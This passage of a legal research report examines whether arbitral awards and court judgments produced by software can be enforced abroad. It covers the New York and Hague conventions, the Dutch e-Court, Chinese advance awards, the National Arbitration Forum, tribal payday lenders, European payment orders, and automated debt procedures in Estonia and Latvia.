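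Once a court has annulled the award, the parties' earlier consent cannot revive it. Before then, consent may persuade the court at the seat that nothing went wrong, and France, Switzerland and a few other countries let parties to international arbitrations waive the right to seek annulment. French courts have repeatedly enforced awards annulled elsewhere. They rely on Article VII of the treaty, which lets a winner use the enforcing state's own law where that is more generous, and French law on international awards does not list annulment at the seat as a ground for refusing enforcement. The possibility of annulment gives the café little protection if the company has chosen a host state whose courts are unlikely to annul a machine-made award.

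The remaining ground for refusing enforcement is public policy. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog article on enforcement argues that a fair procedure includes a decision that reflects genuine deliberation, which a model that generates probable text cannot supply. No enforcing court appears to have adopted that argument. A court would also have to look beyond the result, because an order to pay €2,000 in overdue rent does not in itself offend public policy. The Quebec judge declined to look beyond the result on this ground. The café would have to persuade the judge that the way the decision was made is itself a basic matter of justice. French judges might be receptive, since a working group of France's highest civil court concluded in April 2025 that adjudication must remain human-led, though its report is not a ruling.

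Nappert holds that an agreement to use AI can override the grounds the losing party must prove, but never public policy. Ast thinks courts should respect informed consent between sophisticated businesses and reserve public policy for protecting people who could not understand what they were accepting. The two views would often lead to the same result, because a contract cannot stop a judge from considering public policy but can affect whether the judge finds a violation. A wholesaler whose lawyers negotiated the software clause would have a weaker objection than a café owner who signed a standard lease. Ortolani adds that consent might not cure a breach of the EU AI Act.

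### When a human signs what the software decided

A company that wanted to avoid these questions would pay a human to sign the award. The legal position then depends heavily on whether the parties agreed to this in advance or did not know that the signer did not decide the case.

When the parties do not know that a machine wrote the award, the nearest precedents concern tribunal secretaries, usually junior lawyers who help arbitrators with administration and sometimes with drafting. Countries differ on how much a secretary may do. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) describes writing the first draft of an award in South Africa in 1999 as assistant to the arbitrator Peter Reynolds. Reynolds had explained what the award should decide, and he revised the draft heavily. The losing company learned of this from Reynolds's fee notes and went to court. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld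 the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. It held that the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

Russia made a similar complaint about awards of some $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. It relied on a linguist's analysis concluding that the tribunal's assistant had written much of the text. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected the objection in 2020. It is therefore difficult to challenge an award on the ground that someone other than the arbitrators wrote it, even with expert evidence.

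The South African test separates deciding from drafting, so an arbitrator who reached a conclusion and then told software to write it up would pass, even if the software wrote every word. The Quebec court was stricter because it treated writing the reasons as part of the decision. Under either approach, the order of work matters. Reynolds formed a view before the assistant began to write. An arbitrator who first sees the case through a program's draft may agree with it without ever having formed a view, and neither the arbitrator nor anyone else can easily tell whether this has happened.

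The losing party usually cannot prove any of this. Milo's opponents had fee notes, and the Quebec claimants had citations that anyone could look up. Law360 quotes the practitioner Jeffrey Hamera calling the Quebec case something of an anomaly because the arbitrator had not checked citations, as is current practice. As tools improve and arbitrators learn to check, that kind of evidence will become rarer, leaving circumstantial evidence such as an arbitrator signing four hundred awards in an afternoon.

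The parties may instead agree from the start that the arbitrator will issue the software's output unchanged as an award. Ortolani compares this to a consent award, in which a tribunal records the parties' settlement. UNCITRAL's model law gives such an award the same status as any other, and American courts have enforced consent awards under the New York Convention, although the treaty does not mention them.

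The comparison with settlements is imperfect. Parties to a settlement know its terms when they ask for the award, whereas parties to a software clause accept an outcome that nobody knows yet. Under the model law, a tribunal may also refuse to record a settlement, while this arbitrator has promised to sign whatever result the software produces. A court might conclude that the signer is something like a notary rather than an arbitrator, which would reopen the question of whether the document is an award.

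A similar arrangement has worked at least once, in Mexico. Kleros, Ast's platform, sends disputes to anonymous jurors picked at random from people who have staked its digital tokens. Jurors earn money if they vote with the majority and lose some of their stake if they don't. In a dispute over a lease, a human arbitrator put the case to Kleros, as the arbitration agreement provided, and based the award on the jurors' answer, which favoured the landlord. A court in the state of Jalisco enforced the award in 2021. This supports Ortolani's comparison, because the court gave effect to a decision that the signing arbitrator had taken from elsewhere. But the jurors were people and the award was domestic, so the court had no reason to consider the New York Convention or whether a machine can decide.

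### Which awards run the greatest risk?

| Type of award | Debtor's best objection | Can the debtor prove it? | Likely risk of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted: a human judges the merits and signs | The award relies on outside or invented material | Only if the errors show | Close to that of an ordinary award |
| Machine-drafted: software decides and a human signs | The arbitrator gave away the mandate | Rarely, unless the parties agreed to it openly | Higher, but mostly if someone finds out |
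| Fully machine-made: no human takes part | It is not an award, or it violates public policy | Yes, usually from the award itself | Highest |

AI-assisted awards carry the least risk of being refused enforcement, because every approach discussed above allows AI help that leaves the judgment to the arbitrator. Awards from California may become an exception in 2027, when the state's ban on delegating any part of a decision to generative AI should take effect.

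The order of the other two depends on how much the debtor knows. A café that could prove a human had secretly signed a machine's decision would probably have a better case than one that had knowingly agreed to software, because the company would have deceived it. Most cafés could not prove that, so courts would enforce many such awards without noticing anything unusual. A fully machine-made award shows its origin, so the judge can raise public policy even if the café does not appear, as many debtors never do.

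The formula for p also oversimplifies one risk of fully machine-made awards. Courts refuse ordinary awards for reasons particular to each case, such as a notice sent to the wrong address, so a company with five thousand claims can expect a fairly steady share of refusals. But if a country's highest court held that software cannot make an award, all of the company's machine-made awards would fail there at once. The company could reduce that risk by having a person sign each award, but the awards could still be refused if someone discovered how little the signer had done.

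## What happened when mass debt decisions from permissive forums reached the courts?

Courts in the Netherlands, China and the United States have faced bulk debt claims that creditors sent to private forums because those forums were cheaper or more favourable than the ordinary courts. These cases were domestic, so no judge applied the New York Convention, and most predate modern AI. Only the Dutch forum is known to have let software decide cases, and its program followed fixed rules. No court seems yet to have faced thousands of machine-made awards from a foreign host state, but the domestic cases are useful evidence of how debtors react to bulk claims and who notices when a forum treats debtors badly.

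### The Dutch e-Court

e-Court opened in 2009 as a private online service for settling disputes. At first its rulings had only the force of a contract, which does not let a creditor seize property, so a notary recorded each one in a deed that bailiffs could enforce. According to Bauw (2018), in *Geschillen als handelswaar*, the government objected that consumers had not chosen this knowingly and freely. The professional bodies of notaries and bailiffs then forbade their members to cooperate. e-Court switched to arbitration, where a court has to grant exequatur before a bailiff can act.

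That check stopped some early cases. On 7 October 2011, courts in Almelo and Zutphen refused exequatur for two default awards, one for T-Mobile and one for a water company, because nothing showed that the customers had been able to defend themselves, the legal news site Advocatie reported. In an Almelo ruling from the same year, the contract had never mentioned arbitration, and the court held that a customer does not agree to it by doing nothing. A year later the court accepted a clause added to a company's standard terms after the customer signed, because the company had announced the change and the customer had not objected. A business could therefore meet the consent requirement by sending out new terms.

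From 2014 e-Court handled only debt collection. Netjes and Lodder (2019) describe the procedure in *e-Court*. A clause in the creditor's standard terms let it choose arbitration and gave the consumer one month to insist on a state court instead, as Dutch consumer law requires. The month began when a letter arrived from the bailiff firm GGN. If the consumer did not opt out, the first round opened at nine on a Monday and closed at five that Friday. During that week the consumer could upload a defence and, until Wednesday afternoon, ask for a hearing. If the consumer filed a defence, the two sides answered each other in a second week, and then a human arbitrator decided. If the consumer stayed silent, e-Court granted the claim unless it was clearly unlawful or unfounded.

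Software made these default decisions. It identified the parties, checked that e-Court had authority, chose a template, worked out the result and produced a digitally signed award. A human arbitrator had earlier reviewed the creditor's standard terms, but only spot-checked the individual awards issued in his or her name. Netjes and Lodder accept that Dutch law requires a human arbitrator, and regard the signature as an appropriate solution. e-Court issued these awards for years, although they were in substance machine-made and the Dutch statute appears to rule out such decisions.

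#### How large it became

Netjes and Lodder put the caseload at 20,000 claims in 2017 and report a forecast of more than 40,000 for 2018. They also report that 94% of Dutch health insurers had the clause in their terms, which matters because health insurance is compulsory. The Minister voor Rechtsbescherming (2018), the Dutch minister for legal protection, told parliament that the 94% figure came from e-Court and that not every insurer with the clause used it. Those that did reported between 6,500 and more than 20,000 cases each for 2017, though some ended in a settlement. The two sets of caseload figures are hard to reconcile, perhaps because one counts summonses and the other counts claims that e-Court handled. The courts could not easily say how many awards they had approved, because their systems did not record them separately.

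The low price attracted creditors. In its slides, GGN (2018), which had a commercial interest in the scheme, offered an enforceable ruling for €85 before tax, compared with €117 in court for debts up to €500 and €470 for larger debts. But the court charged €124 for each exequatur. e-Court repeatedly tried to cover many awards with a single application, which a court refused to allow in 2013. e-Court would not explain how €85 could cover a fee of €124. Netjes and Lodder assume that creditors paid the difference. If so, arbitration cost more than going to court for debts up to €500 and less for larger debts.

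#### Why it stopped

In January 2018 a report by two social counsellors, who advise people in debt, and a series of press articles attacked e-Court as a "robot judge". One article led members of parliament to ask about an arbitrator who reportedly signed awards without looking at them and never spoke to the parties. In a letter to the lower house, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (Tweede Kamer, 2018), the minister listed the main concerns and acknowledged that judges disagreed about how far their "summary" check of an award should go.

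Accounts differ on whether the courts or e-Court itself halted the scheme before the Supreme Court could rule on it. Netjes and Lodder write that the courts, on the advice of a national body of judges, stopped granting exequatur until the Supreme Court had ruled. Bauw writes that the judges decided in April to refer questions to the Supreme Court with the next application, and that e-Court then withdrew all its applications. Either way, the awards stopped, and the Supreme Court seems never to have answered the questions, since it needed an application to rule on.

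#### The defence and the critics

Netjes and Lodder at first largely agreed with the critics but concluded that the objections were political or protectionist. Their legal test comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which treats an arbitration agreement as a partial waiver of the right to a fair trial. The waiver must be free and unambiguous, and the procedure must keep basic safeguards. They concede that consent is probably not voluntary when nearly every insurer uses the same clause and everyone must buy insurance. They argue that the opt-out solves this because it lets the consumer choose a state court after the dispute has arisen.

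Few debtors used the opt-out. At a debate in Amsterdam, the journalist Tim Staal said that only six people had ever chosen the state court (de Ruiter, 2018, *The robot judge of e-Court*). Netjes and Lodder mention 33,000 procedures, so if the two counts cover the same period, about one person in 5,500 used the right. Some debtors may have preferred the cheaper forum, but the letter explained the right only under its fifth point. Netjes and Lodder thought that e-Court should ask for explicit consent if it ever reopened.

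Their stronger point is that Dutch district courts also decide most debt claims by default, with only a marginal check. e-Court's software screened every claim for odd amounts, while the courts relied on random checks, and nobody had proved any of its calculations wrong. A later ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer reports a similar complaint about Belgium's official procedure for undisputed debts, in which four judges were involved in 26,000 cases a year.

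But a correctly calculated debt may still be unlawful. Judges must check, without being asked, whether a term in a consumer contract is unfair and whether the collection costs exceed the legal limit, even if the consumer never appears. The minister did not know how far e-Court made these checks. Buitenweg, a member of parliament, cited a report when she told the Tweede Kamer that judges usually reached a different conclusion from e-Court.

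The two sides also disagree about e-Court's independence. Bauw argues that arbitrators could hardly reject many claims when e-Court depended on contracts with the companies that brought them. e-Court told Netjes and Lodder that it had no such contracts. The clause was one-sided in any case, because an insurer could take a claim for an unpaid premium to e-Court but a customer could not take a claim for an unpaid medical bill there.

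Later disputes were more about fees than the awards. The minister believed that bailiffs had no legal basis for charging debtors for the summons to arbitration, a fee given as €133 in one parliamentary question. In October 2019 a disciplinary appeal court ruled on a bailiff firm's conduct. The minister's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2019) respond to a news headline that GGN would have to compensate tens of thousands of customers after the ruling. Van Apeldoorn (2020), who worked for GGN, believed that many courts had seen e-Court as a threat because it cut their caseload by 20%. He also reported that since December 2019 most judges had checked every consumer claim for unfair terms, so the state courts had become stricter in how they handled claims against debtors who did not respond.

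### China's awards before default

Chinese online lenders went further and obtained the award before the borrower had missed a payment, a practice Chinese lawyers called "arbitration in advance". The lender and borrower signed a settlement agreement along with the loan. An arbitration commission, one of some 250 local bodies that handle domestic cases, then turned the settlement into an award or a mediation statement, either of which a court can enforce. If the borrower later fell behind, the lender could go straight to the enforcement court.

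Arbitration could also protect a high interest rate. *Judicial interpretations & arbitration* (Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2018) describes a case from Shangrao, Jiangxi province, in which a borrower asked a court to set aside an award that ignored the official cap on interest in private loans. The court treated the award as the tribunal's own independent judgment. A court hearing the loan dispute itself would have had to apply the cap.

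By 2018 courts in Guangdong were unsure whether to enforce advance awards, which arbitration commissions had made before any dispute arose, and the provincial high court asked the Supreme People's Court. In a reply that took effect in June 2018, the Supreme People's Court held that commissions can decide only disputes that have already arisen under the Arbitration Law. Courts therefore had to reject applications to enforce advance awards and dismiss those they had already accepted.

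The reply also covered awards made without a real procedure. A commission breaks the law if it skips the hearing or mediation and converts a settlement signed in advance into an award, or if it denies the borrower basic rights, such as the right to challenge the arbitrator, submit evidence and answer the claim. A lender cannot defend a converted settlement by citing a clause in which the borrower waived the procedure. The court extended all these rules to other kinds of contract.

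A court could compare the date of an advance award with the date of the missed payment and reject the application without any action by the borrower. Most other objections had to come from the borrower. Under the Supreme People's Court's *Provisions of the SPC on Several Issues Concerning the Handling of Cases* (2018), in force since March of that year, a debtor who wants a court to refuse to enforce an award must apply within fifteen days of receiving the enforcement notice.

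The reply does not include the number of awards affected, and there seems to be no reliable public total. It also did not order lenders to return money they had already collected. It is still the clearest example of a high court barring a whole category of awards at once, and a similar bar is the main risk for fully machine-made awards.

### The National Arbitration Forum

The National Arbitration Forum was a private company in Minnesota that American banks and credit card issuers named in their standard contracts. A creditor filed a claim, the Forum notified the cardholder, and an arbitrator usually decided the case from documents, without a hearing. The creditor then asked a court to confirm the award, which turned it into a judgment that could be used to take part of the debtor's wages. In 2006 the Forum handled about 214,000 consumer debt claims.

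California required arbitration providers to publish data on their consumer cases. In 2007, the consumer group Public Citizen found from these data that companies had won 94% of the roughly 19,000 Forum cases that an arbitrator decided. That figure alone does not prove bias, since most people sued over credit card debt do owe money and creditors also win nearly all undisputed claims in court.

The stronger evidence concerned the Forum's ownership. Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the Forum in July 2009, alleging that it had presented itself as independent while an investment group with a stake in it also controlled a large debt collection business. The Forum settled within days and agreed to stop taking consumer cases. The American Arbitration Association, which now runs the AI Arbitrator, suspended its own consumer debt collection programme the same month.

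No single debtor could have brought this about, because each cardholder saw only one claim and one arbitrator, and the alleged conflict of interest lay in corporate records that only an investigator could demand. The settlement did not itself annul the awards the Forum had already issued. The Federal Arbitration Act gives a losing party three months to ask a court to set an award aside, so that deadline had passed for most of the people who had lost.

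The Forum's exit left many contracts naming an arbitrator that no longer took the work, and federal appeals courts disagreed about whether to allow a replacement. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2010 because it considered the choice of the Forum essential to the agreement. The Third Circuit in 2012 and the Seventh in 2013 allowed a substitute. The coffee-machine company would run a similar risk if its lease named one software provider and that provider closed.

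### Payday lenders and tribal arbitration

The American case closest to jurisdictional arbitrage involves Native American tribes, which have their own governments, laws and courts and are largely exempt from state law on their reservations. Payday lenders, who make small loans at very high interest, set up businesses that were on a reservation or owned by a tribe and lent online to people in states that capped interest. Under the loan contracts, tribal law applied instead of state and federal law, and disputes went to arbitration.

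James Hayes of Virginia borrowed $2,600 from Western Sky, a lender owned by a member of the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe. At an annual rate of about 139%, he would have repaid roughly $14,000. The contract provided for arbitration by an authorised representative of the tribe under the tribe's consumer dispute rules, but the tribe had no such rules and did not conduct arbitrations. The contract also stated that no federal law applied to the loan.

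Without waiting for a claim against him, Hayes joined other borrowers in suing Delbert Services, the company collecting on the loans, for breaking federal debt collection law. Delbert asked the court to send the case to arbitration, but the Fourth Circuit refused in Hayes v. Delbert (2016). Parties may choose the law that governs a contract and the forum for their disputes, but the court held that they may not use arbitration to give up the protection of federal statutes altogether.

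Gingras v. Think Finance (2019) concerned a lender owned by the Chippewa Cree Tribe in Montana. Two women in Vermont, which capped interest at 24%, had borrowed at rates between about 198% and 376%. Their contract was more carefully drafted than Western Sky's, since the borrower could choose an established arbitration body. But the arbitrator had to apply tribal law, and the tribe's court could set aside an award that departed from it. The Second Circuit held the arbitration clause unenforceable because it was designed to avoid federal and state consumer protection laws.

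The lenders hardly needed awards, because their contracts let them take payments directly from borrowers' bank accounts. The arbitration clause served mainly to keep borrowers out of court. Judges therefore had to decide only whether to enforce the clause, before any arbitrator had ruled.

### Who objected, and when?

| Forum | Who raised the decisive objection | Stage | What the creditors had already collected |
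|---|---|---|---|
| e-Court | Social counsellors and journalists, followed by judges | Application for exequatur | Payments on several years of awards, with no public count |
| Chinese advance awards | Enforcement courts, through the Guangdong high court | Application for enforcement | Unknown |
| National Arbitration Forum | Minnesota's attorney general | Lawsuit against the Forum itself | Payments on awards from a caseload of 214,000 claims in 2006 alone |
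| Tribal lenders | Borrowers who sued | Before any arbitration | Loan payments taken from bank accounts, without awards |

Timing affected how much a court could repair. The tribal borrowers acted before any decision had been made, so a ruling in their favour restored their full right to sue. In the other cases, the intervention came after years of awards and mainly affected future cases. e-Court had been issuing arbitral awards since at least 2011, and Dutch judges did not stop them until 2018, although every award needed their permission.

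That long delay weakens the assumption that exequatur protects debtors automatically. A judge who receives one award sees an ordinary unpaid bill. Only someone looking at thousands of cases together could see the doubtful features of e-Court, such as how few people opted out and who paid the arbitrators. The American episode was similar, but there California's disclosure law made the figures available. The minister had no such figures for e-Court, which declined to give him its annual caseload, saying it was commercially sensitive.

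### The problem of silent defendants

Most people who receive a debt claim never answer it. Only 12% of defendants responded in e-Court, according to Netjes and Lodder, so about 17,600 of the 20,000 claims in 2017 would have gone ahead without a defence. Many of these debtors owed the money, and others may have been too overwhelmed to open the letter. But a defence that debtors must raise themselves cannot help those who never respond.

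If a share r of debtors take part, and a defence succeeds with probability s when a debtor raises it, courts refuse r × s of the awards. With r at 12%, even a defence that never failed would block only 12% of awards. In the invented café example, courts would have to refuse 29% to deter the company, so a state could give debtors a perfect defence and still not stop it. The real share might be higher than 12%, because some people who ignore an arbitration react when a bailiff freezes their account, but it would have to more than double to reach 29%.

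A ground that the judge applies without being asked does not have this limit, because it also covers cases where the debtor stays silent. The Chinese reply worked this way. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar step in Asturcom v. Rodríguez Nogueira (2009), which concerned a Spanish mobile phone customer who owed €669.60, took no part in the arbitration and missed the deadline for challenging the award. The court held that a judge asked to enforce such an award must examine whether the arbitration clause was unfair, if national law allows judges to raise comparable domestic rules themselves. It gave the EU's protection against unfair consumer terms the same standing as national public policy.

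Judges have less room under the New York Convention, because arbitrability and public policy are the only grounds they can raise on their own initiative. In 2011, the Dutch courts objected that nothing showed the customers could defend themselves. That objection would normally fail against a foreign award if the customer did not appear, unless the judge treated the defect as a public policy issue.

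The reasoning in Asturcom gives European judges a way to do that for consumers, and a court could probably apply it to a foreign award as well as a domestic one. It would not help the café, because the EU rules on unfair terms protect consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade, and the café owner leases the coffee machine for the business. If the café ignored the claim, a judge could refuse the award only by deciding, without any argument from the café, that a decision by software offends public policy or that such a dispute cannot go to arbitration.

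## Can a court judgment produced by software be enforced in another country?

e-Court and the National Arbitration Forum needed a judge's permission before a creditor could seize anything. State courts issue enforceable orders themselves, and some now use software to do it when a debtor doesn't respond. Inside the EU, court orders that no judge has examined already take effect abroad, and the enforcing state has fewer grounds for refusing them than Article V provides for an arbitral award.

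### The European payment order

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1896/2006* (2006) created a procedure for collecting undisputed debts when the creditor or the debtor lives in a different member state from the court. Every member state except Denmark takes part. The creditor fills in a standard form with the amount, the reason for the debt and a description of the evidence. Under Article 8 the court decides from this form alone whether the claim "appears to be founded", and the check "may take the form of an automated procedure". According to the recitals, a judge need not carry out this check.

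If the application passes, the court normally issues the order within 30 days. Under Article 12 the order must carry a notice that it rests only on the creditor's information, which the court has not verified. The debtor then has 30 days from delivery to send back a form objecting to the claim, and need not give reasons or hire a lawyer. If the debtor objects, the case moves to ordinary court proceedings, unless the creditor has asked to drop it at that point. If no objection arrives, the court declares the order enforceable.

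Article 19 abolishes exequatur for these orders, so the creditor can go straight to the enforcement authorities in another member state with a copy and, where necessary, a translation. Under Article 22, the courts there can refuse enforcement on only two grounds. Either the order conflicts with an earlier decision between the same parties on the same claim, and the debtor could not have raised the conflict in the original proceedings, or the debtor has already paid. The same article forbids review of the substance, and the public policy exception does not apply.

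The debtor must raise any other complaint in the country that issued the order. Article 20 allows a late review there if, for example, the order arrived too late for the debtor to prepare a defence or the court was clearly wrong to issue it. While that review is pending, the enforcing court can restrict enforcement or, in exceptional cases, suspend it.

The European Union justified this arrangement by mutual trust between courts that apply the same minimum standards. Most of those standards concern how the order reaches the debtor, which must be by one of a fixed list of methods, such as personal delivery or a letter with a signed receipt. In eco cosmetics (2014) the EU's Court of Justice held that debtors who had never properly received an order must have a remedy under national law.

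The leasing company could use this procedure against cafés in the EU today. EU rules generally let two businesses agree on a court, so its leases could name the German courts. The Amtsgericht Wedding in Berlin handles all applications for European payment orders in Germany. According to Santaló Goris (2020), in *Bondora*, a clerk there only checks that the creditor has completed the form properly. If a café in Lyon ignored the order, the company could have the café's French bank account frozen without any French judge looking at the claim. In the formula for the value of a claim, p would be close to zero.

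When a debtor doesn't object, the Berlin procedure gives the company most of what it wanted from a foreign software tribunal, but a café that objects gets an ordinary trial before a human judge.

### Consumers and the Bondora ruling

The regulation blocks this kind of arbitrage against consumers. Under Article 6(2), only the courts of the country where a consumer lives can issue a European payment order against them. A lender therefore can't seek an order in Berlin against a borrower who lives in Spain, and how much of the decision is made by software depends on the borrower's country.

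Creditors in Spain used the European payment order procedure to avoid a different rule. From 2015, Spanish judges had to check consumer contracts for unfair terms before issuing a domestic payment order. The European procedure, which the same courts ran, included no such check, and Spanish law barred creditors from attaching documents to the form. Santaló Goris reports that the number of European orders from Spanish courts rose by 798.3% in 2018. In the court at Vigo, applications rose from 38 to 223. No other country for which Santaló Goris had figures had a similar rise.

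Many of these debts were purely Spanish until a bank assigned them to an investment fund or collection company in another member state. The assignment made the case "cross-border", which allowed the new creditor to use the European procedure. Unlike in the earlier examples of jurisdictional arbitrage, the debtor and the court stayed where they were and only the creditor's location changed. This is still a well-documented case of creditors moving debts on paper to avoid a check on the merits.

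Bondora, an Estonian lender, applied for payment orders against two Spanish consumers, one in Vigo and one in Barcelona. Both courts asked to see the loan contract, and Bondora refused, citing the Spanish rule on documents. The courts referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which held in *Bondora AS v Carlos V. C. and XY* (2019) that a court may demand the contract terms and check them for unfairness on its own initiative, and that national law may not prevent this. The right to object was not enough protection because, as the CJEU had explained in earlier cases on national payment orders, consumers may miss a short deadline, fear the cost of a trial or not know their rights.

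Lawyers disagree about how much national courts must now do. According to EAPIL's *European Payment Order and Consumer Protection* (2020), a post on the blog of the European Association of Private International Law, the ruling in effect requires creditors to submit the contract in consumer cases. Santaló Goris thinks it only gives courts the power to ask for more documents. On that reading, Spanish judges will use the power routinely, because they already do so in domestic cases, while the Berlin court will probably keep its current practice. The power has little effect in a procedure designed so that nobody has to look at the file.

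Kalamees and Sein (2020) saw the same weakness in national payment orders, where sellers can quite easily avoid the check on unfair terms because courts need not demand evidence. The CJEU has since gone further for national orders, holding in two joined cases that a court enforcing an unopposed payment order must be able to examine the contract for unfair terms, even if no court has done so before (Agence Europe, *Court of Justice clarifies scope of EU law prohibiting unfair contract terms*).

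### Estonia's payment orders and the "robot judge"

In March 2019, Wired magazine reported that Estonia was designing a robot judge for small claims, and the story spread widely. The Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) and denied ever having such a project or even the ambition. López Rodríguez's *Eficacia transfronteriza de decisiones judiciales asistidas por inteligencia artificial* (2025) still lists the Estonian robot judge among real experiences with automated justice.

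Estonia does have a payment order procedure for domestic debts, run by a single court department in the town of Haapsalu. The software tracks deadlines, then generates and sends all the documents, which need no signature. In 2022 the ministry said that officials still handled the cases and checked details such as the debtor's address, but that it planned to automate more. IDEAL, a research project at the University of Naples, has since said that the orders are issued by a judge, an assistant judge or the information system itself. European payment orders do not go through the Haapsalu department, so it is unclear whether Estonia issues those automatically too.

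Härmand explains that an automatically generated Estonian payment order is a final decision, which the court can certify as a judgment for use in other EU member states. The EU's ordinary rules on judgments then apply, so the debtor can invoke public policy to oppose enforcement.

Estonian courts later agreed to stop using the procedure for consumer credit claims for the time being, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. The law requires a court to check whether the lender lent responsibly, which it cannot do in a procedure without evidence. Härmand, speaking as head of the civil division at Harju, told ERR that "we're just creating more debtors". A debt collector objected, in ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*, that a lawsuit costs the debtor about twenty times as much in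 fees.

The suspension may explain much of the fall in Estonia's payment order caseload. Estonian courts received 31,120 payment order cases in 2025, 34.3% fewer than the year before (Luha, *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025*). That implies about 47,400 cases in 2024.

In Latvia, by contrast, courts decide simple debt claims of up to €15,000 automatically, with no judge assessing the individual case, under a law in force since 1 July 2026, according to the Latvian parliament's notice *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (Saeima, 2026). Debtors have 30 days to object instead of 14, and the court can correct the system's errors itself or at a party's request. These decisions are machine-made in the strict sense, and they come from a state court. The procedure is still limited to simple claims, for which the law already fixed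 the criteria that judges applied, and an objection takes the case out of it.

### AI in Chinese courts

Chinese courts use AI in cases that require more judgment than a payment order. Härmand describes a system called Xiaozhi, which courts have used for consumer credit and private loan disputes. Officially it is an assistant that a judge operates. It transcribes the hearing, lists the factual questions to settle, assembles the evidence into a chain and reconstructs the history of the loan. By the end of 2019 it could also question the parties and draft the judgment.

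Härmand had the impression that the judge has little room to change the list of questions. If so, the software shapes the outcome even when a human signs the judgment. But Härmand relied on academic studies and press reports, and found no public information on the data used to train the system. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court told Chinese courts that AI may assist judges but never decide in their place, however far the technology advances. Officially, then, a judgment drafted with Xiaozhi is a judge's decision made with AI assistance, and a foreign court would have little evidence that the software had decided the case.

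Parties have sought to enforce Chinese judgments abroad, including in the 65 American cases in Wang's study. Because China has ratified neither Hague treaty, foreign courts decide these requests under domestic law or bilateral treaties.

### When is the output of software a "judgment" of a "court"?

Under EU case law, a decision can count as a judgment even if no judge weighed the claim. In Hengst Import (1995), the CJEU treated an Italian payment order as a judgment because the debtor could have contested it before it became enforceable. Unopposed orders from Estonia and Latvia should qualify for the same reason.

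Who issues the order also matters. In Pula Parking (2017), a Croatian notary had issued a writ against a German driver over an unpaid parking ticket. As with a payment order, the driver could object and take the matter to a court, but the CJEU held that Croatian notaries issuing such writs are not "courts" under the EU's rules on judgments. Member states trust each other's decisions because they come from bodies that guarantee independence and a chance for both sides to be heard. A program that a court runs as part of its own procedure would probably count as the court acting, but a private company's program would not, even if the host state gave its results the force of law.

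The Hague Judgments Convention covers decisions from further afield. Article 3 defines a judgment as any decision on the merits given by a court, whatever its name. This includes default judgments, since Article 12 lists the extra proof a creditor needs for one, but not interim measures. The treaty does not define "court" or require a judge. Because it mentions an "officer of the court" only in connection with costs, a debtor could argue that a decision on the merits must come from a judge. That argument is weak, because court staff enter default judgments on money claims in some member countries, including England.

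López Rodríguez takes a stricter view. Spanish law on foreign judgments requires a decision by a competent court after both sides had a chance to be heard, and López Rodríguez infers that a judge must be answerable for it. If software developers and technicians shape the outcome, the decision is harder to attribute to the court. This is a serious objection for contested cases, but for unopposed debts it conflicts with the EU's payment order regulation, which has provided for automated examination since 2006.

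### The links that the Hague Convention requires

A machine-made judgment from a host state's court would next have to satisfy Article 5 of the convention, which requires at least one link between the case and that state. The main links are:

| Link with the state that gave the judgment | Against a business | Against a consumer or employee |
|---|---|---|
| The debtor lived there when the case began | Counts | Counts |
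| The debtor accepted the court's authority during the case | Counts | Counts only if the debtor told the court so |
| The debtor argued the merits without contesting the court's authority | Counts | Does not count |
| The debtor had to perform the contract there | Usually counts | Does not count |
| The contract named that court, but not as the only one | Counts | Does not count |

An online lender whose terms and conditions included a clause choosing a host state's courts could not rely on that clause against a borrower abroad. The café owner is not a consumer and lacks this protection, so a clause in the lease would be enough for the leasing company. If that clause gave the host state's courts exclusive jurisdiction, the 2005 Hague convention would apply instead. Both countries must belong to whichever treaty applies. The company has less choice than with arbitration, but the connection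 with the host state can be just as weak.

Once a link exists, Article 4 bars the enforcing court from reviewing the merits. A judge in Lyon could not recalculate the rent or ask whether the software had misread the lease. Article 7 lists the grounds on which the judge may refuse enforcement, and two of them could support an objection to software. The first applies if the café shows that it did not receive the claim in time to prepare a defence. The second is public policy, which expressly includes cases where the particular proceedings violated the enforcing state's fundamental principles of procedural fairness.

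That wording helps the café because the judge can examine how this case was decided, regardless of the general quality of the host state's courts, and applies the enforcing state's own standards of fairness. However, the incompatibility must be "manifest", which excludes doubtful cases, and the café still has to explain what was unfair.

### What can the enforcing judge find out?

A judge asked to enforce a foreign judgment receives very little information about it. Under Article 12 of the Hague Judgments Convention, the creditor supplies a certified copy of the judgment, proof that it is enforceable in the country that issued it and, for a default judgment, proof that the defendant received the claim. In the EU, a standard certificate accompanies the judgment. It records whether the defendant appeared and when they received the claim documents, but has no entry for the use of software.

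According to Härmand, a judge can learn more about a foreign court's use of AI by reviewing evidence from the parties, asking the other country's authorities, or doing the research alone. Estonian law requires judges in recognition cases to investigate on their own initiative, and Härmand thinks this includes finding out whether a court used AI and to what extent. Härmand considers asking the other country's central judicial authority probably the best method, because public sources seldom describe these systems clearly.

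Estonian courts use one program, Salme, to transcribe hearings and another, Krat, to remove personal data from published judgments. Neither program decides anything, but Härmand, who was studying courts at home, still had to look for details about them in the public procurement register.

All three methods depend on somebody suspecting that software was involved. A foreign court could also answer that its system only assisted the judge, and rules on the secrecy of deliberations would often let it say nothing more. If a judgment does not show whether the Hague convention's conditions are met, Article 12 lets the court asked to enforce it require any necessary documents. A judge who has doubts could use that power to ask for a description of the procedure, though no court seems to have used it to learn about AI.

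López Rodríguez argues that the EU's rules on judgments need no amendment for AI, because courts can apply the existing grounds of public policy and the right to a defence. Judgments in which AI materially influenced the outcome would get closer scrutiny, and those where it only managed documents would pass automatically. This rule makes sense for judges who know what the software did, but most will not know. López Rodríguez also proposes an international body to supervise and certify the AI that courts use, to strengthen trust in these systems.

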